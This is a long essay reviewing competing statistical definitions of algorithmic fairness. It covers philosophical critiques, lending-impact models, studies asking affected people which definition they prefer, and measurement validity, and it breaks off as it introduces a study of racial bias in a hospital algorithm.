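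In the same year Darlington put the rival definitions into a common form, as limits on how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. Cleary's definition then implies a correlation of 0.4 between group membership and test scores (0.2 divided by 0.5), and Thorndike's implies 0.2. A third definition, close to equalized odds, implies 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5), and a fourth, close to statistical parity, implies zero. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in success. Oddly, Cleary's definition allows a worse test to correlate more strongly with group membership and still pass. Thorndike's definition lies midway between Cleary's and the third, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

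By 1976 psychologists had written down equal opportunity, predictive parity and equalized odds, decades before computer scientists did. Work on definitions then stopped almost at once. Several of the researchers had concluded that each definition contained a value judgement that could not be derived from statistics. Petersen and Novick, who had formulated equalized odds, wanted to maximise expected social benefit instead, but that requires someone to decide how much equal opportunity is worth. Test developers turned to the narrower problem of checking whether people of equal ability from different groups answer individual questions correctly equally often, and they still do this today. Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal opportunity in 1973, wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

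In 1981 the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank job candidates only against members of their own ethnic group. The practice became very controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### Coins in two rooms

Philosophers have tried again since the dispute over COMPAS. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from the premise that a condition cannot be necessary for fairness if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it. He then describes such an algorithm. People receive coins at random, each labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and go at random to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the label as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest,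 the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all fail even though the base rates are equal, because room A has mostly clear cases while room B has coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5. Of the eleven statistical conditions Hedden considers, only calibration within groups holds, so he concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness. He accepts that violating them can be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair.

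Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example leaves out what makes predictions about people contentious. A welfare applicant has no label describing her in particular, as each coin does, and a model gives her a score of 0.3 because of what other applicants did. Viganò and colleagues accept Hedden's argument but deny that it applies to most machine learning (Hertweck 2023).

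Hedden has a partial answer. If the people scored by any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour are randomly assigned to two rooms, the same violations can appear without unfairness to either room. As he acknowledges, this works only because nobody has ever been disadvantaged for being in a particular room. His argument refutes the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups, but what critics of COMPAS claimed about black and white defendants in Florida could still be true.

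Calibration has problems of its own. Hedden favours it because a score then has the same evidential value whatever the person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 200 applicants have a score of 0.3, with these (invented) shares of undue claims:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30% |
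| Women | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The score is calibrated by sex and by age separately, but the same score corresponds to a 40% risk for a woman of 50 and a 20% risk for a man of 50. Dividing people into finer groups could change the figures again, and Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Somebody therefore has to choose which groups matter, and the definition of calibration provides no basis for that choice.

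Calibration also takes developers little effort to achieve. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training produces it in many settings. If calibration were the only statistical requirement, many models would meet it without anyone having thought about fairness.

### Beliefs and actions

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues against focusing on equal predictive accuracy, because it concerns what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what the official does. She instead compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. A court that detains people it considers dangerous implicitly decides how many harmless people it is willing to detain to avoid releasing one dangerous person. Hellman argues that it should weigh these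 errors the same way for everyone, so a different ratio in one group is a reason for suspicion. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS imply about 1.5 mistaken flags for each missed reoffender among black defendants, and about 0.75 among white defendants.

Hedden's coins are a good counterexample to the strong view that unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives constitute unfairness. The ratio is three to one in room A and one to one in room B, although the algorithm used the same threshold for both. Different base rates can also make the ratios unequal. In the welfare example, the model has the same error rates for both groups, but it makes 10 mistaken flags and misses 10 undue claims in group A, compared with 16 and 4 in group B. Hellman can accept both cases because she holds only that unequal ratios suggest unfairness. Her measure is therefore a useful prompt to check whether unequal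 ratios come from the threshold, the base rates or the quality of the data.

Hedden and Hellman are also partly answering different questions. Instead of looking for a single criterion, Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, proposes asking separately whether the predictions are systematically wrong for some group and whether the decisions distribute benefits justly. How a prediction is used can weaken or even reverse a group's objection to its errors. If a high COMPAS score led to an offer of help instead of detention, black defendants would have less reason to object to their higher rate of false positives.

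### When equal error rates require unequal standards

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that imposing parity can harm the groups it is meant to help. They start from the harms and benefits that the decision-maker weighs. A court should detain a defendant if the expected harm from release exceeds the harm of detention, which gives one risk threshold for all defendants. But a group's error rates depend on the risk of everyone in it, including people far from the threshold. Two groups with different distributions of risk will therefore have different error rates under the same threshold, and a court that wants equal error rates has to depart from that threshold for some defendants.

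If a prediction of heads in the coin example meant detention, the court could equalise the false positive rates by releasing some people in room B with a 60% risk. If their likely victims also live in room B, this would expose the group it was meant to protect to more crime. Or the court could detain some people in room A with a 12.5% risk while people in room B with a 40% risk go free, which would harm room A without helping room B.

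This argument depends heavily on the risk scores being right. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, a single threshold on predicted arrest holds the groups to different standards of behaviour. The argument also depends on whose interests set the threshold. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias encode the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and treat any departure from them as bias. Errors can also harm some people more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by Robert Long that fairness calls for different thresholds where a mistake burdens one group more. For example, a bail payment that a wealthy defendant barely notices can keep a poor one in jail. With these corrections, Corbett-Davies and Goel's reasoning could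 support treating groups differently.

### Can a causal model change someone's race?

To test for counterfactual fairness, a developer changes a person's group in a causal model and recalculates everything that the group affects. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that race and sex cannot be separated from their supposed effects in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts their example of an algorithm that has no data on applicants' sex but learns that a mathematics degree predicts success as a programmer. The usual causal model would treat the degree as influenced by sex. But if being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in a given society, the degree partly constitutes sex rather than being a separate effect of it.

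The same reasoning applies to race if low social status and close police attention are part of what race is. A developer who changes a person's race in the model but holds these facts fixed has changed only part of their race. If the developer lets them change too, the model counts part of race as an effect of race. In the Dutch student grants case, someone would first have to decide whether living near one's parents results from having a migration background or is part of that background, which data on distances could not show.

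Naftali Weinberger replies that causal models can deal with the *signals* of race instead, such as a name on a job application. A researcher can send employers two applications that differ only in the name and interpret the difference in replies without a theory of race. This seems right for any decision-maker who reacts to a signal. It helps less with the Dutch rule, which used no name or country of origin, only a distance that happened to differ between groups.

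In its strongest form, the objection counts against every definition that identifies groups by a label in the data, including statistical parity. That is hard to accept, because a simple record of migration background was enough to show that the Dutch rule labelled some students "high risk" twice as often as others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker version, which requires anyone who uses such a measure to state and defend a view of what race or sex is. This defence matters most for counterfactual fairness, because its result depends on which facts the developer allows to change along with the group.

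### From the algorithm to the institution

All the positions so far evaluate a prediction or a decision. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, wants to evaluate the social conditions around it. The definitions conflict because base rates differ, and in cases such as arrest these differences often result from earlier injustice. Someone who compares definitions takes the differences and the consequences of a bad score as given. Green would try to change both, for instance by reducing the inequalities that lead to arrest or making less depend on the score. He and Hu wrote in 2018 that it is "mistaking the map for the territory" to call an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness.

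Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion from almost the opposite view of algorithms. If a fair algorithm contributes to an unjust result, he suggests reforming criminal justice or the tax system, or acting differently on the predictions, before changing the algorithm. However, a developer can do little about the tax system. Lazar and Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), look for a middle way between telling engineers to build just societies and telling them to care only about model performance. They consider a model unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonable losses for others. An engineer can act on this standard, although there is much room to disagree about which losses are unreasonable.

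*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025), a book chapter published in 2026, goes further. Narayanan is a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, which he describes as an exercise in disillusionment. He argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the officials, the rules and the chances of appeal, so asking whether one component is fair is a category error. The usual definitions describe statistical properties of one component, and these are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

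His best evidence for the loose connection comes from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than black defendants after judges began to use risk scores in bail decisions. The scores were no more biased than the judges' own discretion had been. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties increased releases much more than judges in more mixed urban areas did. Within a single county, releases rose by similar amounts for black and white defendants. Testing the scores alone could not have revealed that judges in different counties would respond to them so differently.

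Other harms involve no disparity between the usual groups. Narayanan doubts that software for assessing job applicants on video measures anything relevant to the job. Journalists found that adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised a candidate's score on one such product. A product like that could pass a bias audit because it is equally useless for everyone. Employers use these tools mainly for low-paid work, so the indignity falls mostly on poorer people, but a fairness definition applied to one system at a time cannot capture that.

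Narayanan thinks the statistics have some value. The textbook treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system, and objects only to using them as constraints that a model must satisfy. "Category error" is arguably too strong a name for this position. Doctors have good reasons to measure a fever even though it is not a property of the infection. The important question is how closely a metric is connected with people's welfare, which researchers can study for a particular kind of decision.

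### When a fairness definition lowers credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a threshold, which can differ between groups. A borrower's score rises if they repay and falls if they default. The researchers calculate how a group's average score changes after one round of loans. They assume that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

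An invented example shows how the model works. A minority makes up a tenth of the applicants. Of every 100 minority applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. Of every 100 majority applicants, 70 have a 90% chance and the other 30 have a 50% chance. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it needs a repayment chance of at least 75% to avoid losing money on average. Repaying adds 40 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 80, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%.

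| Share of the minority who receive a loan | Average change in the minority's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (bank maximises profit) | +5.6 |
| 40% (best for the minority) | +6.4 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% (statistical parity) | −3.2 |
| 73% (equal opportunity) | −4.2 |

Without any constraint, the bank lends to 70% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Under statistical parity, it lends to 70% of both, because it would lose less on some bad loans to the small minority than by refusing profitable customers in the majority. Many of the new borrowers default, and the minority ends up with lower scores than if none of its members had received a loan. In this example, equal opportunity requires even more loans to the minority and harms it more.

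The result changes with the numbers. If the two groups were equally large, the bank would meet statistical parity by lending to 40% of each, which is the best rate for the minority. Liu and colleagues prove that both definitions can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is better in general. Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit.

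Whether a fairness constraint helps also depends on errors in the scores. Suppose the 60 people to whom the bank gives a 40% chance of repaying actually have a 70% chance. Lending to 70% of the minority would then raise its average score by 7.6 points. Liu and colleagues show more generally that such underestimation widens the range of cases in which fairness constraints help.

Narayanan is therefore right that we learn little about outcomes just from knowing that a model passes a fairness test. But someone who also knows the size of the groups, the effect of a loan and the quality of the scores can calculate what outcomes a definition will produce, and can look for a better rule. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most, while limiting how much profit the bank loses. In the example, that rate would be 40% if the bank accepts the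 cost.

The model follows only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. Statistical parity can look better over more rounds. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated lending with about 300,000 credit scores. It found that parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left everyone better off, though this result depended on the starting conditions.

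Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, looked for cases in which a fairer policy is also better for the lender. This can happen if disadvantaged applicants near the lender's break-even point become less costly to serve next time after getting a loan than after being refused one. With real credit score data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse than fairer ones on both fairness and the lender's results, if the lender counted only the results of loans it made. If the lender counted accuracy instead, its results could improve because applicants had become less creditworthy, which does not benefit the applicants.

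### Matching definitions to decisions

Argument can narrow the choice considerably once people agree on what a decision is for. Loi and co-authors propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm from the decision, whatever their race or sex. For a fraud check, the obvious feature is whether the money is due, so people with proper claims should face the same risk of a needless inspection in every group, which requires equal false positive rates. Predictive parity is the relevant definition for an inspector deciding how seriously to take a flag. If an agency wants to tell people about a benefit that all of them can claim, nothing justifies reaching one group less often, so statistical parity fits.

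Patty and Penn (2023) show in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that statistical fairness is in general disconnected from people's welfare, but they also give conditions under which equal error rates amount to no individual envying another. An agency can learn from mathematical arguments like these that the definition it chose does not match its own aim.

Fairness definitions do not determine what the aim of a decision should be. A lender can treat ability to repay as the feature that justifies a refusal, or object that discrimination by employers reduced that ability. Definitions also do not determine how many needless inspections are worth one prevented fraud. Research can inform such judgements. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between becoming the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short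 detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. But a court would still have to decide whether these preferences should bind it.

Narayanan gives Amazon's choice of where to offer free same-day delivery as an example of a question that scholarship cannot settle. In 2016 journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to have access to the service. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. Some fairness definition fits almost any view of how far the company should make up for a history of segregation it did not cause. Narayanan thinks the public should decide this through democratic politics.

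## Does asking the people affected settle the choice?

If scholars cannot agree on a fairness definition, developers could ask the people the system will affect. Researchers have tried this with crowd workers, potential loan applicants and members of the public in several countries. Few people have a ready opinion about equalized odds, so researchers have to elicit one, and their method affects the answer.

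### Judging decisions and comparing models

The simplest task is to show people a decision and ask whether it is fair. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, gave 58 people without AI training a list of 1,000 loan applications with a model's decisions. Participants had 20 minutes to mark decisions as fair or unfair, and could also change the weight the model gave each feature. The task requires no knowledge of metrics and can bring up concerns that the usual metrics leave out. The feature that most participants reweighted was whether the applicant owned a car, and on average they wanted it to count much less.

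However, nobody can tell from a single decision whether a system satisfies statistical parity or equalized odds, because both compare rates across many people. Someone who marks a refusal as unfair may simply think the applicant would have repaid.

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 Americans to rate three ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants. If the applicants' repayment rates were 70% and 40%, for example, the lender could give everything to the first applicant, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates, about $31,800 and $18,200. Participants rated the proportional division fairer than the equal one for every pair of rates. The paper's term for proportional division is "calibrated fairness", which is unrelated to calibration within groups. Another 1,800 people were also told the applicants' race.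 At 70% and 40%, they rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate only if that applicant was white. These results are hard to apply to decisions that cannot be divided, such as whether to inspect a benefit claim.

Researchers can also infer which definition of fairness people favor from their choices between models. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed participants ten invented people, what happened to each, and what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program picked the next pair of algorithms that would best distinguish between four definitions. Statistical parity best matched the answers of 80 of 100 participants when the algorithms predicted crime, and 73 of 100 when they predicted skin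 cancer. The researchers had expected people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

This method can only find a definition that the researchers included. It may also favour the definition that is easiest to see in the data, since counting how many black women an algorithm predicts will reoffend takes less effort than working out an error rate. Srivastava and her co-authors checked this by showing participants a menu with the metrics already calculated. Statistical parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario.

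### Picking from a list

Explaining the definitions and letting people choose is more direct, but it only works if people understand the explanations. Saha, Schumann and colleagues presented definitions as hiring rules in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), such as offering jobs to the same fraction of unqualified men and unqualified women. They found that non-experts struggled to understand equalized odds.

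Comprehension was also a problem in the largest survey. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States to choose a fairness metric for hiring, a school art prize and an employee award. The options were statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and "quantitative parity", which requires selecting the same number of people from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. Americans and Japanese most often chose equal opportunity, while the French favoured quantitative parity and the Chinese equalized odds. Choices varied more by country than by gender or religion.

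These results cover only the 1,533 people who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly. In France, 241 out of 1,000 did. If every question had four possible answers, as the first two did, about 11% of people who guessed every answer would have passed, so many of the French answers could be guesses. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that French participants may have chosen at random and picked the option at the top of the list. The English questionnaire printed with the paper also describes statistical parity, which it calls "equal ratio", using the text for quantitative parity. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the French have a different idea of fairness.

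Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, worked with far fewer people and gave them much more help. Each of 30 participants spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a credit-rating model. Participants chose the features on which the model should treat people equally, picked a metric for each feature, and set the largest departure from equality they would accept. The analysis covers 26 of them and leaves out four who thought fairness meant judging applicants by what they could afford, a view that did not fit the tasks.

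The 26 participants chose six features to check on average. Experts who use the same data typically check three: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Fifteen participants also wanted equal treatment for people with and without a registered telephone number. Twenty used different metrics for different features, and nobody chose statistical parity. Most accepted only departures of less than 6%, whereas experts commonly allow 10% or 20%. Such strict limits are hard to check on small samples. The study's test set had 200 applicants, so a gap of three percentage points between two groups of 100 would be three people.

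Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, but in a simpler version than Kusner and colleagues proposed. It required the decision to stay the same if one feature changed and all the others stayed the same. A model that never uses sex passes this test automatically, even if it uses self-employment as a proxy for sex. The Dutch student grants rule would also have passed it for migration background, despite its unequal results. It would be useful to know how many participants would have kept their choice after seeing that case.

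### Writing criteria of one's own

A list of metrics leaves out views that none of them expresses. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, therefore asked 18 people to describe fairness in a credit-rating system in their own words. After an introduction to eight standard metrics, participants turned their ideas into testable criteria with the help of software and researchers. They produced 47:

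| Kind of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 |
| A new formula for outcomes | 6 |
| A rule about how the model may use features | 18 |

Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric concerned age or gender. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as people in other jobs. Asking only about legally protected groups would have missed this concern. Ten of the 18 rules about features banned certain features from training. This is fairness through unawareness again, and the remaining features can still act as proxies for the banned ones.

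People can also write criteria that are hard to satisfy together. One participant required that changing a person's gender never change the prediction, and also that men and women receive good ratings equally often. In the earlier example of self-employed benefit applicants, a model that ignores sex meets the first requirement but flags twice as many men as women. The agency could equalise the flags by using sex, which breaks the first requirement, or by ignoring self-employment, which would make the model worse at finding errors. Someone still has to show participants what they would have to give up to get what they value, and whoever does this may influence their answers, as may the metrics they see beforehand.

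### Do the answers agree?

Sasaki and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies. Cheng and co-authors interviewed 12 Americans, who were social workers or had children, about predicting child maltreatment. Sengewald and co-authors surveyed 258 people in Germany about recruitment. Together with the studies above, they give this picture:

| Study | Decision | Most common preference |
|---|---|---|
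| Saxena and colleagues, 2018 | Dividing a loan | Shares in proportion to repayment rates |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2019 | Predicting crime and skin cancer | Statistical parity |
| Cheng and co-authors, 2021 | Predicting child maltreatment | Equalized odds, by a small margin |
| Sengewald and co-authors, 2023 | Recruitment | Equalized odds |
| Sasaki and colleagues, 2024 | Hiring and awards | Different in different countries |
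| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | Credit rating | Counterfactual fairness |

The results disagree, but the studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why. For example, the participants who favoured statistical parity in 2019 could not have chosen counterfactual fairness, because it was not among the four definitions tested. Some of the variation is probably reasonable, since different decisions may call for different definitions. In *Statistical Equity* (2020), crowd workers strongly preferred a notion of equity related to affirmative action in two of four scenarios.

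A person's answer can also change from one decision to another, or after more thought. In the four-country survey, only 30% to 40% of participants in each country chose the same metric for all three decisions. In the credit-rating study, ten of the 26 people changed their priorities after working through the metrics. They may have learned something, which would be a good reason to change, but a quick survey would have recorded opinions they did not hold for long.

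People's answers can be ambiguous because of the options they are given. Srivastava and colleagues asked participants to choose between three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, and the most equal was right for 86% of both. More participants chose the most accurate one when mistakes could lead to deaths or years in jail, and the researchers concluded that participants valued accuracy over equality. But the most equal algorithm was also less accurate for women, so someone who cared only about women would have rejected it too.

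Even if everyone had firm and well-informed preferences, the developer would still have to combine them. Luo, Nakao and colleagues suggest taking the most popular choices, having participants negotiate, or searching for a model that satisfies as many demands as possible. Majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a third of the participants rank statistical parity first, equalized odds second and predictive parity third. Another third prefer equalized odds, then predictive parity, then statistical parity. The rest prefer predictive parity, then statistical parity, then equalized odds. By two to one, statistical parity then beats equalized odds, equalized odds beats predictive parity, and predictive parity beats statistical parity. If participants vote on two definitions at a time and drop the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

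### Who takes part, and what they can change

Kiva is an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend as little as $25 to borrowers around the world. Its recommendations influence which borrowers lenders see. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees planned search results and emails for lenders, picked the three factors that mattered most for fairness, and discussed who would gain or lose.

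One employee suggested rotating loans like stalls at a farmers' market, so that every borrower sometimes gets a good position. Another worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which loans have the most impact. Recommending loans similar to earlier ones may keep lenders coming back, which helps borrowers overall, but it favours some borrowers over others. The employees also raised issues that a comparison of funding rates would not show, such as the advantage of a clear photograph of a smiling face.

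Each workshop agreed on three indicators of fairness, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. A popular choice was the number of lenders who become regular users. More regular lenders probably mean more funded loans, but Kiva would also want them for its own benefit. The researchers chose employees as participants because they will decide what Kiva changes. No borrowers took part, so the workshops cannot show whether borrowers would accept this indicator as a measure of fairness.

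*Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) describes four levels of participation, taken from Delgado and co-authors. In *consultation*, people help improve the user's experience. In *inclusion*, their values enter the design, and in *collaboration*, they decide on features of the system. Only *ownership* lets them take part throughout and help decide what the system is for. Someone who picks a metric for an existing credit model has no say in whether the bank should use such a model.

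Critics call it "participation washing" when organisations present people as participants without giving them real influence. The studies above show how easy this would be. A company that already wanted statistical parity could present pairs of algorithms as the 2019 study did, while one that wanted to ignore protected attributes could ask people to write rules about features. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) mention the danger of participation washing in *Beyond Predictions*, but their method for balancing stakeholders' preferences also accepts synthesised preferences in place of expressed ones. An organisation could make its consultation more credible by announcing beforehand which options are open and how the answers will determine the choice, because a consultation is for show if no possible answer could change the design.

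### The democratic case

One argument for participation does not depend on whether it reduces disparities. A fairness definition helps determine who is harmed by mistakes, and knowing more statistics than a benefit applicant does not entitle a developer to choose the definition alone. People who have to live under a rule have a claim to a say in it, just as citizens are entitled to vote whether or not they choose better policies than experts would. Gibin and colleagues connect lay participation in AI design with democratisation, and argue that it requires shifting power from experts to lay people.

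This argument supports doing more than a survey. Twenty-six volunteers can't stand in for an electorate, and people other than benefit applicants also have an interest in how an agency spends public money. A majority may also share the prejudices that a fairness definition should guard against, a risk that Luo, Nakao and colleagues raise about adopting the most popular choices. An elected body seems better suited to making the decision, provided it has to hear applicants and explain its decision publicly, and legal rights protect minorities. It could also decide not to use a model.

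### Does consultation reduce disparities?

No study appears to have followed a consultation through to a measured change in disparities among real applicants. The closest is the work of Taka and colleagues, who retrained loan models on participants' feedback, treating each decision marked unfair as a mistake. They then repeated the experiment with 66 new participants, who could watch some of the gaps between groups change as they gave feedback. The table shows the approval rate of the least approved group divided by that of the most approved group, so 1 would mean statistical parity:

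| Models trained on everyone's feedback | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, before feedback | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| First study, after | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Second study, before feedback | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Second study, after, using "unfair" marks | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Second study, after, also using feature weights | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The improvements in the first study were tiny, and in the second, the gaps by gender and age widened even though participants could see them. Participants may not consider this a failure. Before the second study, 31 of the 66 said that fairness meant treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, while 25 chose a statement about disadvantaged groups. In an earlier experiment, *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), participants' changes to feature weights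 made a model fairer overall on one group metric, although some people's changes made it less fair. Both experiments measured the effects on stored data, not on new applicants.

A field study would need to compare what happened after the consultation with what would have happened without it. A benefits agency could have its developers commit to a fairness definition, then let applicants choose one independently, and randomly assign new claims to the two resulting models. To estimate error rates, the agency would have to inspect a random sample of unflagged claims in both groups. It would also have to track delays and hardship as well as flags.

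The study would also need many people. Suppose that under the developers' model 10% of proper claims in one group and 15% in the other lead to a needless inspection, and that the applicants' choice lowers the second figure to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual level of statistical significance, the agency would need about 1,250 proper claims from each group under each model, or 5,000 in total. If the developers and the applicants chose the same definition, the study could stop there, since the consultation would not have changed the model.

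## What does social science change about what a model predicts?

Developers use the target label, such as whether an official refused a payment, to check whether a model meets a fairness definition, no matter who chose the definition. Computer scientists mostly judge a model by how well it predicts that label for new cases. Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists would first ask whether the label measures what the agency wants to know. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) proposed using these social scientists' methods to study fairness in machine learning. They argue that many of the known harms come directly from a mismatch between a construct, meaning the concept to be measured, and the number used to represent it.

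### Turning an idea into a number

Nobody can directly observe a construct such as socioeconomic status or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer it from things they can record, and the procedure they use is its *operationalization*. The simplest one for socioeconomic status is income. This assumes that nothing else contributes to status, which misplaces an artist who has a fortune but earns little. It also assumes that the income figure is right. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as

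measured value = true value + error

If the errors average zero in every group, comparisons between group averages are accurate with enough data. Otherwise, the measured gap between two groups is the true gap plus the difference in their average errors. On dating websites, for example, both sexes overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. If men add 2 cm on average and women add 1 cm, the difference between the sexes looks 1 cm larger than it is. *Label bias* is the same problem in a target label, where the mismatch between the label and the construct it is meant to measure differs between groups.

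A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result while the construct stays the same. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One such model gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Universal Credit had a similar problem. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up a claimant's wages over monthly periods that depended on the date of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so get less benefit. DWP might have noticed this by checking whether the same salary gave the same result for every possible claim date.

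*Validity* is about whether the number measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds, all of them matters of degree:

| Validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A measure of socioeconomic status should separate a chief executive from a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out crimes that police never discover, and include false arrests |
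| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A teacher had a low score but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | A measure of socioeconomic status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Patients with the same predicted need for care should be about equally ill |
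| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Low status usually goes with poor health, but students from wealthy families can have low incomes and good health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers rated by test scores have a reason to teach only what is on the test |

Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, can give false reassurance. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests as crimes, but the scores could all be wrong in the same way.

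### Fair on the label, unfair on the construct

Suppose two groups each have 100 benefit applicants, and in each group the money is not due in 20 cases. Officials refuse those 20 in both groups. In group B, they also refuse 10 people with proper claims because they distrust foreign documents. A model learns to predict the refusals perfectly, with these results for groups A and B:

| | Judged by refusals | Judged by whether the money was due |
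|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 20%, 30% | 20%, 30% |
| True positive rate | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| False positive rate | 0%, 0% | 0%, 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 100%, 100% | 100%, 67% |

The model satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity for its label, but it satisfies neither for the construct the label is meant to measure. Predicting the label more accurately would not help, because the model already reproduces the officials' mistakes exactly.

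The ten-point gap in flag rates would be a useful warning, but the same gap would appear if group B really had more undue claims. The agency cannot tell from its records of refusals whether that is the reason. It could learn more by having other officials trained to assess foreign documents review a sample of the files.

The dispute about COMPAS has the same weakness, because ProPublica and Northpointe both counted a new arrest as reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, both sides' figures are inaccurate.

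### Health care costs as a stand-in for need

American hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used product at one large academic hospital. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* names the seller as Optum. The researchers had the software's scores and the medical records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

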